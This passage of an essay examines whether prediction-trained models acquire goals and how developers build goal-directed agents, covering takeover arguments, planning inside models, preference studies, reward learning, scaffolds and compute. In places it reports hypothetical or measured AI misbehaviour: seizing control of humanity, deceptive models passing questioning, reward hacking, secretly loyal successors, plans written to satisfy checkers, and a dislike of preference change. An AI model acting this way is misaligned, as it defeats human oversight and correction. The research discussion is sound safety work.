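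Cohen and Hutter object that including the beings makes the explanation longer without making it fit the data any better. The beings would have to pick our world at random from all the worlds worth influencing, and then pick the right place in it to copy. A predictor could use the shorter hypothesis that the data come from a random world of that kind, without the beings. Either hypothesis would have to specify the same world and the same place in it.

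### Choosing what to think about

Yudkowsky argued in 2008 that a predictive model could come to pursue goals even if its training data contained no agents. As Cohen and Hutter reconstruct the argument, very good prediction sometimes requires deciding where to direct attention and which thoughts to pursue. These decisions need an aim, which is to predict accurately. Most aims are easier to achieve with more resources, and whoever controls humanity has the most resources. The part of the model that directs its attention will notice this and try to take control of humanity.

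Gwern lists choices that a network can make, such as when to consult a memory, and this list supports the early steps of the argument. The argument's distinctive claim is that even the modest aim of predicting well is dangerous in a system that is capable enough at pursuing it.

Cohen and Hutter note that an accurate prediction is a very short-term aim, while the advice to gather resources first makes most sense for long-term ones. But their main objection is about what the attention-director would take its choices to affect, and they compare two possibilities:

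- The director's choices affect only a computation, which ends when the prediction comes out.
- The director's choices change the state of a particular computer on Earth, and through it the rest of the world.

Only a director with the second picture has any reason to seize control. Yet everything in training fits the first picture, because engineers carefully build computers whose calculations don't affect anything outside before they finish. The first picture is also much simpler, so a good learner should prefer it. A hardware flaw might in principle let a calculation affect the outside world, but a director with the first picture wouldn't look for one.

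Cohen and Hutter argue that the second picture requires something extra, even if a model that predicts people well must already know a lot about the Earth, including the computer it runs on. Knowing how the world does go isn't enough for making choices, because the director must also compare choices that it won't end up making. For that it needs a rule that connects each possible choice to a change in the computer, and knowledge of physics doesn't supply the rule. The rule might become easier to learn if later training data included records of the model's earlier outputs and their effects. But using it still wouldn't help the director as long as its aim was to get the present prediction right.

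If Cohen and Hutter are right, a pure imitator of humans may have no danger threshold, or an extremely high one. orthonormal's conclusion would then be better supported than he had reason to think, because the direct path would come first even if hardware were free.

Their argument is only about human extinction, and a model could still do a lot of harm by imitating ordinary human fraudsters. It also assumes that the model imitates humans, so it gives little reassurance about a model predicting another AI. Cohen and Hutter contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents and other long-term planners, which developers train "to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible". They consider these planners a serious danger and want regulators to restrict them. Once a developer rewards a model for results, inhuman competence no longer counts as a mistake, so the argument does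 not cover the combined path.

### Signs of planning and search inside models

Rhyme is a convenient test of whether a model plans, because a poet who doesn't think about the last word until the end of the line will often get stuck. Commenters on orthonormal's 2020 post used it this way. GPT-3 was bad at rhyming, which seemed to be evidence that it didn't plan, but Gwern blamed its tokeniser, the program that cuts text into tokens. The model receives each token as an arbitrary number, which hides the spelling and so most of the clues to the sound. If he was right, GPT-3's bad rhymes were weak evidence about whether it could plan.

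In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for planning inside Claude 3.5 Haiku. They built an approximate copy of the network out of 30 million "features", units that often correspond to a recognisable concept, and traced which features influenced which others. They then tested their findings by strengthening or suppressing features in the original model.

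Researchers gave a language model a line of verse about a man who "saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model's next line ended with "a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model wrote any of the new line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features at the line break, but not elsewhere, tended to make the model write a different line that led to "habit". The "rabbit" features also influenced words in the middle of the line, including "like", which set up the comparison with a rabbit.

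In a random sample of 25 poems, Lindsey and colleagues inserted features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and the model ended the next line with the inserted word 70% of the time. They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems. The model may not always plan, or their approximate copy of the model may have missed the relevant features. Their method gave a satisfying explanation for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published examples from the successes.

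Claude 3.5 Haiku is a commercial assistant that Anthropic had trained well beyond prediction, so this experiment can't show whether prediction alone leads to planning. A later study, *What's the plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026), can, because it included base models, meaning models as they stand after pretraining. It tested 23 open models with between 1 billion and 32 billion parameters, or adjustable weights. For all but one, it compared the base model with the version trained to follow instructions.

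They used a simpler method. They collected lines that rhyme with "pain" and lines that rhyme with "sick", and averaged the model's internal activity near the end of each line. The difference between the two averages gives a steering vector:

steering vector = 1.5 × (average for "pain" lines − average for "sick" lines)

They added this vector to the model's activity at a single position in a new "sick" line. If the model was preparing a rhyme at that position, the next line should end with a word like "rain". They tested 20 pairs of rhyme sounds. In most models, steering produced the new rhyme about as often as the same model produced the correct rhyme without steering. The exceptions were among the models that rhymed worst.

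The change also affected the words before the rhyme. After a first line that ended in "wing", one model wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered it towards words like "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues checked this more systematically by deleting the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, then asking each model to supply the missing word. Nothing left in the text showed that the line came from a rhyme, but every model chose a word with the original rhyme sound more often than chance would predict, so the earlier words in the line must have been leading towards that sound. The researchers also found planning in answers to questions, where steering the model at the question mark could change both the answer and the choice of "a" or "an" before it.

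Base models planned too, including small ones, although they rhymed less reliably than the versions trained to follow instructions. Training on prediction alone is therefore enough to produce some planning. Differences between tokenisers didn't explain why some models rhymed better than others, but Maar and colleagues didn't test GPT-3, so Gwern may have been right about that model.

Planning a rhyme is very different from the planning that worries people. The goal lasts for about ten words, and human poets plan their rhymes too, so learning to do the same helps a model predict poems. It also takes little search, because the model only has to keep track of one or two candidate words and write a line that fits them, which it could do with learned rules of thumb.

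Work on in-context learning comes closer to showing an internal optimiser. In-context learning is a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt while its weights stay the same. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022) worked out weights that make one simplified transformer layer perform a step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. They then trained small transformers to predict missing values in simple regression problems, where the task is to fit a line to data. The trained networks behaved much like gradient descent, and in some cases training found the same weights the researchers had worked out by hand.

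These networks were trained only to predict, and the researchers who trained them call them mesa-optimisers. How dangerous an optimiser is depends mostly on what it optimises and for how long, and these networks only optimised their fit to the examples in one prompt. A new prompt brought a new objective. The problems were also tiny, and the result doesn't establish that a large language model learns from its prompt in the same way. But it does mean that we can't rule out inner optimisers just because a model was trained only to predict.

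### Preferences, and what models learn to expect of AI

A system that pursues goals should prefer some outcomes to others fairly consistently. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mazeika, Yin and colleagues asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked each question several times, with the options in both orders, because a model's answers can vary.

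From the answers they estimated a utility for each outcome, meaning a number for how much the model favours it. Each utility has an average μ and a variance σ², which allows for inconsistent answers. The probability that a model prefers *x* to *y* is then

P(*x* over *y*) = Φ((μₓ − μᵧ) / √(σₓ² + σᵧ²))

where Φ converts the result into a probability between 0 and 1. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose *x* about 84% of the time. When this formula fits the answers well, a single ranking of the outcomes explains most of the model's choices.

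It fitted larger models better. Their preferences also contained fewer cycles, in which a model prefers *x* to *y* and *y* to *z* but also *z* to *x*. Choosing at random would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three options, while the largest models produced one in under 1%. The value that larger models placed on a gamble was closer to the probability-weighted average of the values of its outcomes. They also valued a situation more when it was likely to lead to something they favoured, as a system would if it treated some things as means to others.

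Mazeika and colleagues also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest estimated utility more than 60% of the time. Larger models were less favourable to futures in which their own preferences had changed, though the researchers stress that this doesn't mean the models actively resist changes.

These results are suggestive, but they concern stated choices, and a consistent ranking of outcomes doesn't show that a model will work towards the top one. The results also don't isolate the effect of prediction, because the study's most striking examples come from GPT-4o, a chat assistant that OpenAI had trained extensively after pretraining. Mazeika and colleagues suspect that larger models have similar preferences because their pretraining data overlap. That is reasonable, but similar methods of training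 assistants might have the same effect.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) isolated the effect of what pretraining text says about AI. They trained four models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on about 550 billion tokens, varying only that content. One model was trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same kind of text with most discussion of AI filtered out. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents about AI systems in high-stakes situations. The AIs in these documents behaved badly for one model and well for the other.

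The researchers then told each base model that it was an AI assistant and gave it questions with two possible actions. In one, the assistant is designing its own successor. It can make the successor follow the developers' goals, or secretly make it loyal to the assistant's own values. The artificial documents covered situations like those in one set of questions, which the researchers had drawn from articles and podcasts. They wrote no documents for the other set, which came from textbooks. The models chose the bad action at these rates:

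| Text about AI in training | Questions from articles | Questions from textbooks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AIs behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Documents about good behaviour had by far the largest effect, which extended to questions that had no matching documents. Documents about bad behaviour had a small effect that did not extend to the textbook questions. The effect of the good examples persisted after the researchers trained all four models to follow instructions and give preferred answers, then prompted them to be helpful, harmless and honest. On the article questions, the model that had read about well-behaved AIs chose the bad action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model that had read ordinary text. Even the model that had read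 about badly behaved AIs did better than the ordinary one after this training.

A model that picked at random would choose the bad action half the time. The ordinary model's 45% is close to that, so it may partly reflect uncertainty about the questions rather than a consistent tendency to behave badly. It could also be an average of strong but opposite tendencies on different questions. The fall to 9% is much easier to interpret, because random choice wouldn't produce it.

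Tice and colleagues describe the test as measuring how a model predicts an AI assistant will behave. That makes it the most direct evidence for one step in the argument of *Conditioning Predictive Models*, which is that what a predictor has read about AI systems affects what it predicts an AI will do and, if people treat the prediction as a decision, what happens.

### How far the goals extend

To show that a prediction-only model pursues a goal of its own, researchers would need to find it pursuing the same aim under prompts that call for different characters, and working around obstacles to that aim. No experiment on base models discussed here shows this. A base model's plan for a rhyme lasts only until the end of the line, and the small regression networks solve a new problem with each prompt. Tice and colleagues found tendencies that hold across many questions, but every question presents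 the model as an AI assistant and asks for a single choice, so the tendencies may belong to that character rather than to the model. Researchers could test this by having the same models continue stories about nurses or novelists and checking whether the plots still drift towards AI gaining power.

The lack of such a finding is only weak evidence that large predictors have no lasting goals. The base models in these studies had at most tens of billions of parameters, and if accidental goal-seeking needs as much hardware as orthonormal thought it did, it would probably not appear in them. A deceptive model of the kind described in 2019 would also be hard to catch by questioning, since it would answer as a harmless predictor would.

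A clean test is also becoming harder to run. The web now contains a lot of text written by chat assistants, which their developers trained to be useful as well as to predict. A new model trained on that text will learn to predict those assistants, including any goal-directed habits they have. If the model then behaves as though it has goals, researchers will have to work out whether those goals arose from prediction or the model copied them from systems built on the direct or combined path.

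## How developers build systems that pursue goals

Developers can build an outer optimiser directly instead of waiting for goals to arise by accident in a predictor. They can use reinforcement learning from scratch, apply it to a model that can already predict, write a scaffold around such a model, or try one of several new designs that would learn mainly from experience. These methods differ in where they put the goal and in how much they depend on an already trained predictor. That dependence determines whether the direct path can advance separately from the indirect one.

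### Reinforcement learning from scratch

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go from the rules alone. Its neural network takes in a position and gives a probability for each move, along with a value, which estimates the result of the game on a scale from −1 for a loss to +1 for a win. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, trained the network in a loop:

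1. Start with random weights, so that the probabilities and values mean nothing.
2. Have the program play against itself. Before each move it searches through possible continuations, favouring moves that look promising to the network and that it hasn't yet explored much.
3. Score the finished game by the rules.
4. Adjust the weights so that the values move closer to the actual result and the probabilities move closer to the moves the search preferred.
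5. Play more games with the new weights.

Apart from a small penalty on large weights, step 4 reduces this quantity:

(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π(*a*) log *p*(*a*)

Here *z* is the result of the game and *v* is the network's estimate of it. For each move *a*, π(*a*) is the weight from the search and *p*(*a*) is the network's probability. If the network's estimate was 0.2 in a game it went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64, which training reduces.

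Both terms measure prediction errors, so even this system, the purest example of the direct path, trains its network to predict. The system pursues a goal because its search uses those predictions to choose moves that lead to positions with high values. The search finds better moves than the network first predicted. The network then learns to predict those moves without searching, so the next search starts from better predictions.

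AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, a champion chess program, after four hours of training. In a 100-game match it won 28 games and lost none, although it examined only 80,000 positions per second compared with Stockfish's 70 million. It needed neither human games nor an existing predictive model. Its programmers specified the goal in the scoring rule, and the network learned to estimate the expected score from each position.

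The method needs a fast and accurate simulator. AlphaZero is given the rules, so its search can compute exactly what position each move produces. It can also play as many games as its hardware allows, and Silver and colleagues used 5,000 chips to generate games and only 64 to train the network. The method also needs a clear score, which every finished game of chess provides. A developer who wanted to train a program to run a company this way could not simulate a million company histories overnight, and would have trouble scoring the results.

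DeepMind's next big project, AlphaStar, showed how soon learning from scratch runs into difficulty. It played StarCraft II, a video game in which each player builds an army while seeing only part of the map. The program has about 10²⁶ possible actions at each step and takes thousands of them before it learns whether it has won. *Grandmaster level in StarCraft II using multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Vinyals, Babuschkin and colleagues) gives an example of why trial and error fails here. If an agent that has learned to fight with ground units builds aircraft and uses them badly, it will do worse than before, so it learns to avoid aircraft. It is very unlikely to stumble on the long sequence of actions that would make aircraft useful.

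Vinyals and colleagues began by training a network to predict human players' next actions, using 971,000 recorded games. This imitator was already better than 84% of ranked players. Reinforcement learning then raised the program, which used no search, above 99.8% of them. In a smaller version of the experiment, agents trained with all the human data reached a rating of 1,540, while those trained without any reached 149, below the game's easiest built-in opponent. According to DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), there would have been "almost no chance" of finding successful strategies without some prior knowledge.

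Self-play also caused a problem, because an agent can learn to beat its latest version and forget how to beat an earlier one, like a rock-paper-scissors player who keeps switching to whatever beats the last choice. DeepMind addressed this by creating a league of agents, some of which trained only to find weaknesses in the main ones. Each learning agent played 16,000 matches at once, which would be impossible for most tasks outside a computer.

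AlphaStar thus followed the combined path two years before orthonormal's argument, using recorded games instead of text. It supports the doubt about his third premise, which is that accidental goal-seeking takes more resources than deliberate goal-seeking. Deliberate training can also take impractical amounts of resources if it starts from scratch.

### Reinforcement learning on a pretrained model

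For language models, the procedure is to take a model that has finished pretraining, give it problems with answers a computer can check, and have it make several attempts at each. Training then makes the successful attempts more likely and the failures less likely. The simplest version of the update, called a policy gradient, is

new weights = old weights + η × *A* × ∇ log π(*o* | *q*)

where π(*o* | *q*) is the probability that the model writes attempt *o* in reply to question *q*. The symbol ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights so that the logarithm of this probability rises fastest. The step size η is a small number, and the advantage *A* measures how much better the attempt did than expected. If *A* is positive, the attempt becomes more likely, and if it is negative, less likely.

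AlphaStar's update has the same core, with a second learned estimate to say what result to expect. The Chinese company DeepSeek used a cheaper method for its R1 models, which Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, describe. It compares each attempt with the others at the same question:

*A* = (reward − average reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group

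Suppose a model makes four attempts at a problem and only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each attempt's advantage is its reward minus the average, divided by the standard deviation. This is about +1.73 for the right attempt and about −0.58 for each wrong one. The update then raises the probability of every step in the right attempt, including any that did not help. Over many problems, steps that help appear more often in successes than in failures, so their probability rises the most.

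If all four attempts fail, they get the same reward and the model learns nothing from them. This is why the method needs to start from a good predictor. A model that solves a problem with probability *p* has a 1 − (1 − *p*)¹⁶ chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts. If *p* is 15.6%, that chance is about 93%. If *p* is one in a million, it is about one in 62,500, and nearly all the computation is wasted.

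In DeepSeek's first experiment, Guo and colleagues took DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been through pretraining, and trained it to produce a model called R1-Zero. The model made 16 attempts at each question, and they rewarded it for correct answers and for writing its reasoning and answer in the required format. They gave it no human examples of how to reason. Over 10,400 updates, or about 5.3 million attempts, its average score on AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Taking the most common of 16 answers to each question raised the score to 86.7%.

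R1-Zero's answers also grew longer during training. It began to check its work and try other approaches, and at one stage the word "wait" suddenly became more common. The longer answers bear on Yudkowsky's complaint in 2021 that nobody could run GPT-3 at a greater search depth. A transformer still does a fixed amount of computation for each token, but a model that reasons in writing can spread a search over thousands of tokens. Reinforcement learning on outcomes rewarded R1-Zero for using them well, though DeepSeek's models sometimes reason about easy questions for too long.

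It is harder to say how much of this ability was new. The preprint *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) explains that the pretraining text included a lot of mathematics and code, which let the base model propose plausible solutions for reinforcement learning to select. Some of the web pages also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so the base model may have picked up habits of reasoning from systems already trained to be useful. A later model in the project, which had learned from only a few thousand worked examples, scored 59.0% on the same competition, and reinforcement learning raised its score to 74.0%. Those examples could hardly have taught it that much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must have come from pretraining.

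The method also needs a reliable way to check answers. DeepSeek avoided using a neural network to judge reasoning problems because a model in training tends to find wrong answers that score well with the judge, which is called reward hacking. The team did use such judges for the final R1 model, which also had to be helpful in ordinary conversation, but only in the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because longer use could lead to reward hacking. In software engineering, checking each attempt took so long that DeepSeek did little reinforcement learning on it, and R1 improved little on the company's earlier chat model there. AlphaZero would face the same limits outside board games, though a good predictor makes them less severe because it needs fewer attempts.

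During training, the reward defines the goal. After training, the reward is gone, the weights keep whatever tendencies earned it, and the user's prompt supplies the particular problem. Those tendencies may not match the goal the developers intended, as in the 2019 maze example, where a network could learn to seek either doors or red things. R1-Zero's score shows that training made it better at getting right answers, but not whether the network has an objective of its own or what that objective would be in a situation unlike its training.

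### Scaffolds around a predictor

A scaffold can turn a predictor into an agent without changing its weights. Suppose a user asks for a fix to a program that keeps crashing. The scaffold puts this request into the prompt with a list of commands the model may use. The model writes a command to open a file, the scaffold runs it and adds the file's contents to the prompt, and the model writes the next command. The model might then edit a line and run the program's tests. If a test fails, the scaffold adds the error message to the prompt and the model tries something else. The loop ends when the tests pass or the scaffold reaches a limit on time or money.

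In June 2020, within weeks of getting access to GPT-3 through OpenAI's API, somebody connected it to a computer's command line and tried to make it run by itself. In 2023, a scaffold called AutoGPT became popular by offering to pursue any goal the user typed in, but it tended to get stuck. OpenAI also gave ChatGPT plug-ins that let it use other companies' software. By 2026, coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were reading and editing large codebases and running the code, in loops much like the one above.

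Early scaffolds struggled with long tasks because errors accumulate. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and can't recover from a mistake, it will finish a 50-step task only about 8% of the time (0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 0.08). At 99% per step, it will finish about 61% of the time. Real agents can repair some of their mistakes, so this calculation is too pessimistic, but it explains why a modest improvement in the model can make a nearly useless scaffold worth paying for. The scaffold also has to select what to keep in the prompt, because the model may contradict an early decision that is no longer there.

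In a scaffold, the goal is written in the prompt in ordinary words, and a person can change it by editing the text. A chat model on its own answers and then stops. The scaffold calls the model in a loop so that it keeps working toward the goal. Nearly all the skill still comes from the model, so this method requires a predictor that someone has already trained.

### Scaffolds and finetuning compared

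An agent can become goal-directed through finetuning, through a scaffold, or by imitating a character in its training text. Finetuning means training an existing model further on a narrower task, and reinforcement learning on outcomes is one form of it. An imitated character is unlikely to be an especially capable agent unless someone has worked to make it one.

Owners can see much more of what a scaffolded agent is doing than of what a model finetuned for success is doing. The agent writes out its plans and the smaller goals it passes to other parts of the system, so people can check the text and rewrite the goals. There may be too much for a person to read, but software can help. Finetuning for success gives owners no such text. Training keeps whatever changes to the weights improve the result, and some of these may make the model pursue goals nobody chose or can identify. This is the inner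 optimiser problem again, and it's more serious here than in prediction training because pursuing goals now earns reward directly.

A cautious developer could therefore finetune a model to give honest and useful answers to small questions, and leave any large goal to the scaffold. The scaffold would need care too, because a program that tried thousands of scaffolds and kept whichever did best at one task might settle on one whose real aim does not appear in its messages. Comparing a modest number of designs on many different tasks would be safer, because it is less likely to select for any particular aim.

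Keeping the goal in readable text could put a company at a commercial disadvantage. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, has argued from the history of AI that general methods that use more computation eventually beat systems with human knowledge built in. If he is right, a competitor that trains the model and scaffold together for results may overtake the company. Developers could respond by searching only among readable designs and accepting some loss of performance so that they can check the system, but it is doubtful that they would accept that loss in a close race.

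R1-Zero is a small example of how training can make a model's reasoning less readable. Because only its answers and their format earned reward, its reasoning sometimes mixed English and Chinese, and people found it hard to follow. DeepSeek thinks the mixing came from the base model's bilingual training text. A reader of both languages could still follow the reasoning, so it was far from a private code. But when DeepSeek added a reward for keeping to one language in R1, performance fell slightly, so there was already a small tradeoff between readability and performance.

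Combining finetuning with scaffolding can also undermine the scaffold's main advantage, which is that the agent's written plans are informative as long as the model has no reason to misrepresent them. If finetuning has given the model an aim of its own, it might write plans to satisfy whoever checks them. Even when a plan looks sensible, the person checking it still needs to know where the model's tendency to pursue goals came from.

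### One set of machinery for both sides

Developers combine scaffolds with reinforcement learning because each makes up for a weakness in the other. R1 could not use a search engine or a calculator, but Guo and colleagues remarked that it would not be hard to set up reinforcement learning for tool use. Developers treat a whole run of the scaffold as one attempt. The model works through its loop of commands, a checker looks at the result, such as whether the program now passes its tests, and the policy gradient makes the commands in successful runs more likely. Models trained this way learn to recover from mistakes, the skill early scaffolds most needed. OpenAI trained the model behind its 2025 Codex agent with reinforcement learning on real coding tasks.

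In the combined path, pretraining gives the model knowledge and a first guess at what to do, reinforcement learning favours the guesses that work, and the scaffold lets the model act on them. The system's goal is therefore partly in the prompt, which contains the user's request, and partly in the weights, which contain tendencies that reinforcement learning strengthened. Those tendencies may not match the request.

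In the race that orthonormal described, one team builds agents and another enlarges predictors. DeepSeek did both, using the same base model for its ordinary chat model and for R1, so any improvement to the base model was available to both. R1-Zero shows that a predictor can be converted into an agent, the step that *c* accounted for in the earlier inequality, at least for problems with checkable answers.

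Training for results can also help models that learn by prediction. DeepSeek used R1's written reasoning to train several smaller models, a process called distillation. In this stage the models learned only by predicting R1's text, but they reasoned much better than the versions their original makers had trained to follow instructions. It makes more sense to place them on the combined path than the indirect one, even though their last training stage was imitation. The habits they copied had come from training for results, and DeepSeek chose text that had led to success.

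A project that sets out to build goal-seeking AI could still come first in the sense orthonormal meant, if a predictor converted to pursue goals became dangerous before any unconverted one. To come first as a separate line of research, though, it would need a design that doesn't depend on large text predictors.

### New designs that learn from experience

Sutton and David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, argued in 2025 that learning from human data would not take AI far beyond what people already know. They want agents that learn continuously over months or years from the results of their actions. The rewards would come from measurements of the world, so a health assistant might learn from its user's sleep and resting heart rate. The user could influence which measurements count, but the reward would define the goal, as in AlphaZero.

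Agents that learn for years from ordinary life are still only planned, but part of the approach already works in mathematics. DeepMind's AlphaProof learned to prove theorems by practising on an enormous number of problems, with software checking every step of its proofs. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, it solved three of the six problems. AlphaGeometry 2, a separate DeepMind program for geometry, solved a fourth, and their combined score reached the silver-medal standard. But AlphaProof started from a pretrained language model, and it relied on a perfect checker that takes little compute to run, which most everyday tasks lack.

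Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, published a design in 2022 that puts the goal in a planner. A world model predicts what would follow from each possible action, another part assigns a cost to the predicted outcome, and the planner looks for the actions with the lowest total cost. LeCun wants the world model to predict an abstract summary of what happens next, because most details, such as the movement of every leaf on a tree, are unpredictable and don't matter. Such a system would be an outer optimiser by construction, and its makers could at least inspect the part of the cost that they wrote.

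In 2025, Meta built V-JEPA 2, a small version of LeCun's design. It learned to make predictions by training on more than a million hours of video, then on about 62 hours of recordings of a robot arm. Given a picture of the desired result, it could plan the arm's movements to pick up an object and put it down somewhere else. No one has built the full design, which would plan at several levels, from muscle movements to a journey across the world. LeCun's approach also needs a large predictive model to be trained first, although that model predicts video instead of text.

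Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of AI that resembles the brain, thinks the most dangerous systems may learn as people do. In his account, the cortex and some related areas learn nearly everything from scratch, while older parts of the brain, such as the hypothalamus, supply the drives that make some experiences rewarding. A programmer who copied this would write the reward function and let the system learn the rest. Nobody has built such a system, and Byrnes studies the idea so that people will know how to make one safe before anyone builds one.

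Of these proposals, Byrnes's would depend least on a predictor trained on human text. He points out that training a language model on a sentence in some context makes it more likely to produce that sentence there, while a person who hears an odd remark may just ask what the speaker means. He expects that adding automatic imitation to a brain-like learner would hold back its understanding. Others reply that human data would still help in some form, since people also learn much from watching one another. They add that the first versions of any new method will probably be weak, and that developers will want to combine them with language models that already work. AlphaStar is an example of such a combination, though AlphaZero did without one where it had a perfect simulator. The disagreement is therefore partly about how well a brain-like learner could do in the real world, with no such simulator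 and far fewer attempts to learn from.

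## How much computing power each path needs

In his July 2020 post, orthonormal listed the computing power that developers had used to train several well-known systems. His unit was the petaflop/s-day, which is the work a machine does in a day at 10¹⁵ operations per second. It equals 8.64 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, or floating-point operations, the single additions and multiplications that make up a network's calculations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, has since published its own estimates for the same systems:

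| System | orthonormal's figure (petaflop/s-days) | The same figure in FLOP | Epoch AI's estimate in FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | 1 | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ |
| GPT-2 | 10 | 8.6 × 10²⁰ | 1.9 × 10²¹ |
| GPT-3 | 3,000 | 2.6 × 10²³ | 3.1 × 10²³ |
| AlphaStar | about 30,000 | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 1.1 × 10²³ |

His figure for GPT-3 was about right. His figure for GPT was nearly five times too high, and the one for GPT-2 was less than half of Epoch's estimate. His most serious error was overestimating AlphaStar by a factor of about 24. A rough calculation from the hardware confirms that this figure was too high. DeepMind trained AlphaStar's 12 agents for 44 days, each on 32 of Google's AI processors. If each processor could perform at most 4.2 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, together they could have done at most 6.1 × 10²³ operations in that time, less than a quarter of his figure. At a more realistic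 third of full speed, they would have done about 2 × 10²³.

The error matters because it reverses the comparison between the two paths. A system trained to win had already used ten times as much compute as the largest GPT by orthonormal's figures, but only about a third as much by Epoch's. The systems that learned from scratch used even less. AlphaZero took 1.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and GPT-3's training took about 2,800 times as much. OpenAI Five, which learned the video game Dota 2 by playing against itself, took 6.7 × 10²² FLOP.

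The gap remained in December 2021, when orthonormal spelled out his argument about order. That month DeepMind published both Gopher, a language model that took 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP, and Student of Games, a program for board games and poker that took 3.7 × 10²². The predictor had received 17 times as much compute as the goal-directed program. Superhuman play in a single game took little compute, but nobody had tried to achieve broad competence the same way, so we can't tell from these figures how much compute that would have taken.

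### Training compute since GPT-4

Epoch AI estimates that training GPT-4, released in March 2023, took 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and that GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, took ten times as much. It estimates 3.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP for xAI's Grok 3 and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for Grok 4, which came out in July 2025. On that estimate, Grok 4 took about 1,600 times as much compute as GPT-3.

These figures are uncertain. The estimate for Grok 3 has fallen by a quarter since an earlier entry in the database *Compute-intensive models* put it at 4.64 × 10²⁶ FLOP, based on xAI's training time and number of chips. Epoch's table has no figure for OpenAI's o1, o3 or GPT-5, and there may be no public estimate for any closed frontier model of 2026. Epoch AI separately projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027, by extrapolating a trend rather than counting actual models. In *Frontier training compute*,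 Poleg charts the highest estimate for each month up to August 2026 and warns that the values for recent and undisclosed models may change.

The share of total compute used for reinforcement learning is even harder to find out. The best-documented case is DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which learned to reason from rewards for correct answers. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that its reinforcement learning took 100,000 GPU-hours, or 3.75% of the compute DeepSeek had used for pretraining.

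However, chips do less calculation per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because the model spends most of its time writing attempts, which uses the chips less efficiently. In its cost estimates, Epoch AI assumes that chips achieve 15–35% of their peak speed in pretraining and 5–20% in reinforcement learning. At the middle of both ranges, R1-Zero's share in FLOP would be about half its share in hours, or roughly 2%. But Epoch also estimates 3.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP for the base model and 4.0 × 10²⁴ for the finished R1, an 18% difference that suggests a larger share. R1 had more training than R1-Zero, which may explain some of the disagreement, but estimates clearly vary a lot even for a company that publishes its methods.

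OpenAI releases fewer details, but Khatri and colleagues report that its reinforcement learning compute grew more than tenfold from o1 to o3. SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science* claims that o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series all started from the same base model, GPT-4o, and that 18 months of improvement therefore came from training after pretraining. If so, OpenAI spent those 18 months on the combined path, using the same underlying predictor.

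Grok 4 may be the first frontier model trained with about as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. The evidence is a chart from xAI's launch video, which Ord reproduces in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025). The chart doesn't fit neatly with Epoch's totals. If xAI had started from Grok 3's pretraining and doubled the compute, Grok 4 should have used about 7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, unless Grok 3's total already included a good deal of reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), a post on Digital Applied's marketing blog, reports that Cursor, which makes a coding tool, used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. That base may have been much smaller than a frontier model, which would make its pretraining compute easier to exceed.

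These shares give a first idea of *c*, the extra compute needed to convert a predictor into part of an agent. The extra compute was a few per cent of pretraining compute for R1-Zero and perhaps as much as pretraining compute for Grok 4. But developers chose these amounts to get the best model they could, and the minimum needed to turn a predictor into a capable agent could be much smaller.

### One signal per attempt

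Reinforcement learning takes a lot of computing power partly because the model gets so little feedback for each token it writes. Toby Ord, a philosopher at the University of Oxford, quantifies this in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025), an essay for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. He measures information in bits, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose answers are equally likely.

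Pretraining shows the model the correct next token at every step. Identifying one token out of about 100,000 takes roughly 16 bits, so that is the most a model could learn from each token. The maximum falls to about 11 bits once the model has learned which tokens are common, and a well-trained model learns less because it can usually predict much of what comes next. Ord estimates about 3 bits per token for most of pretraining.

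In reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, the model writes a whole attempt and then finds out only whether it succeeded. If it succeeds with probability *p*, the average information in that result is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

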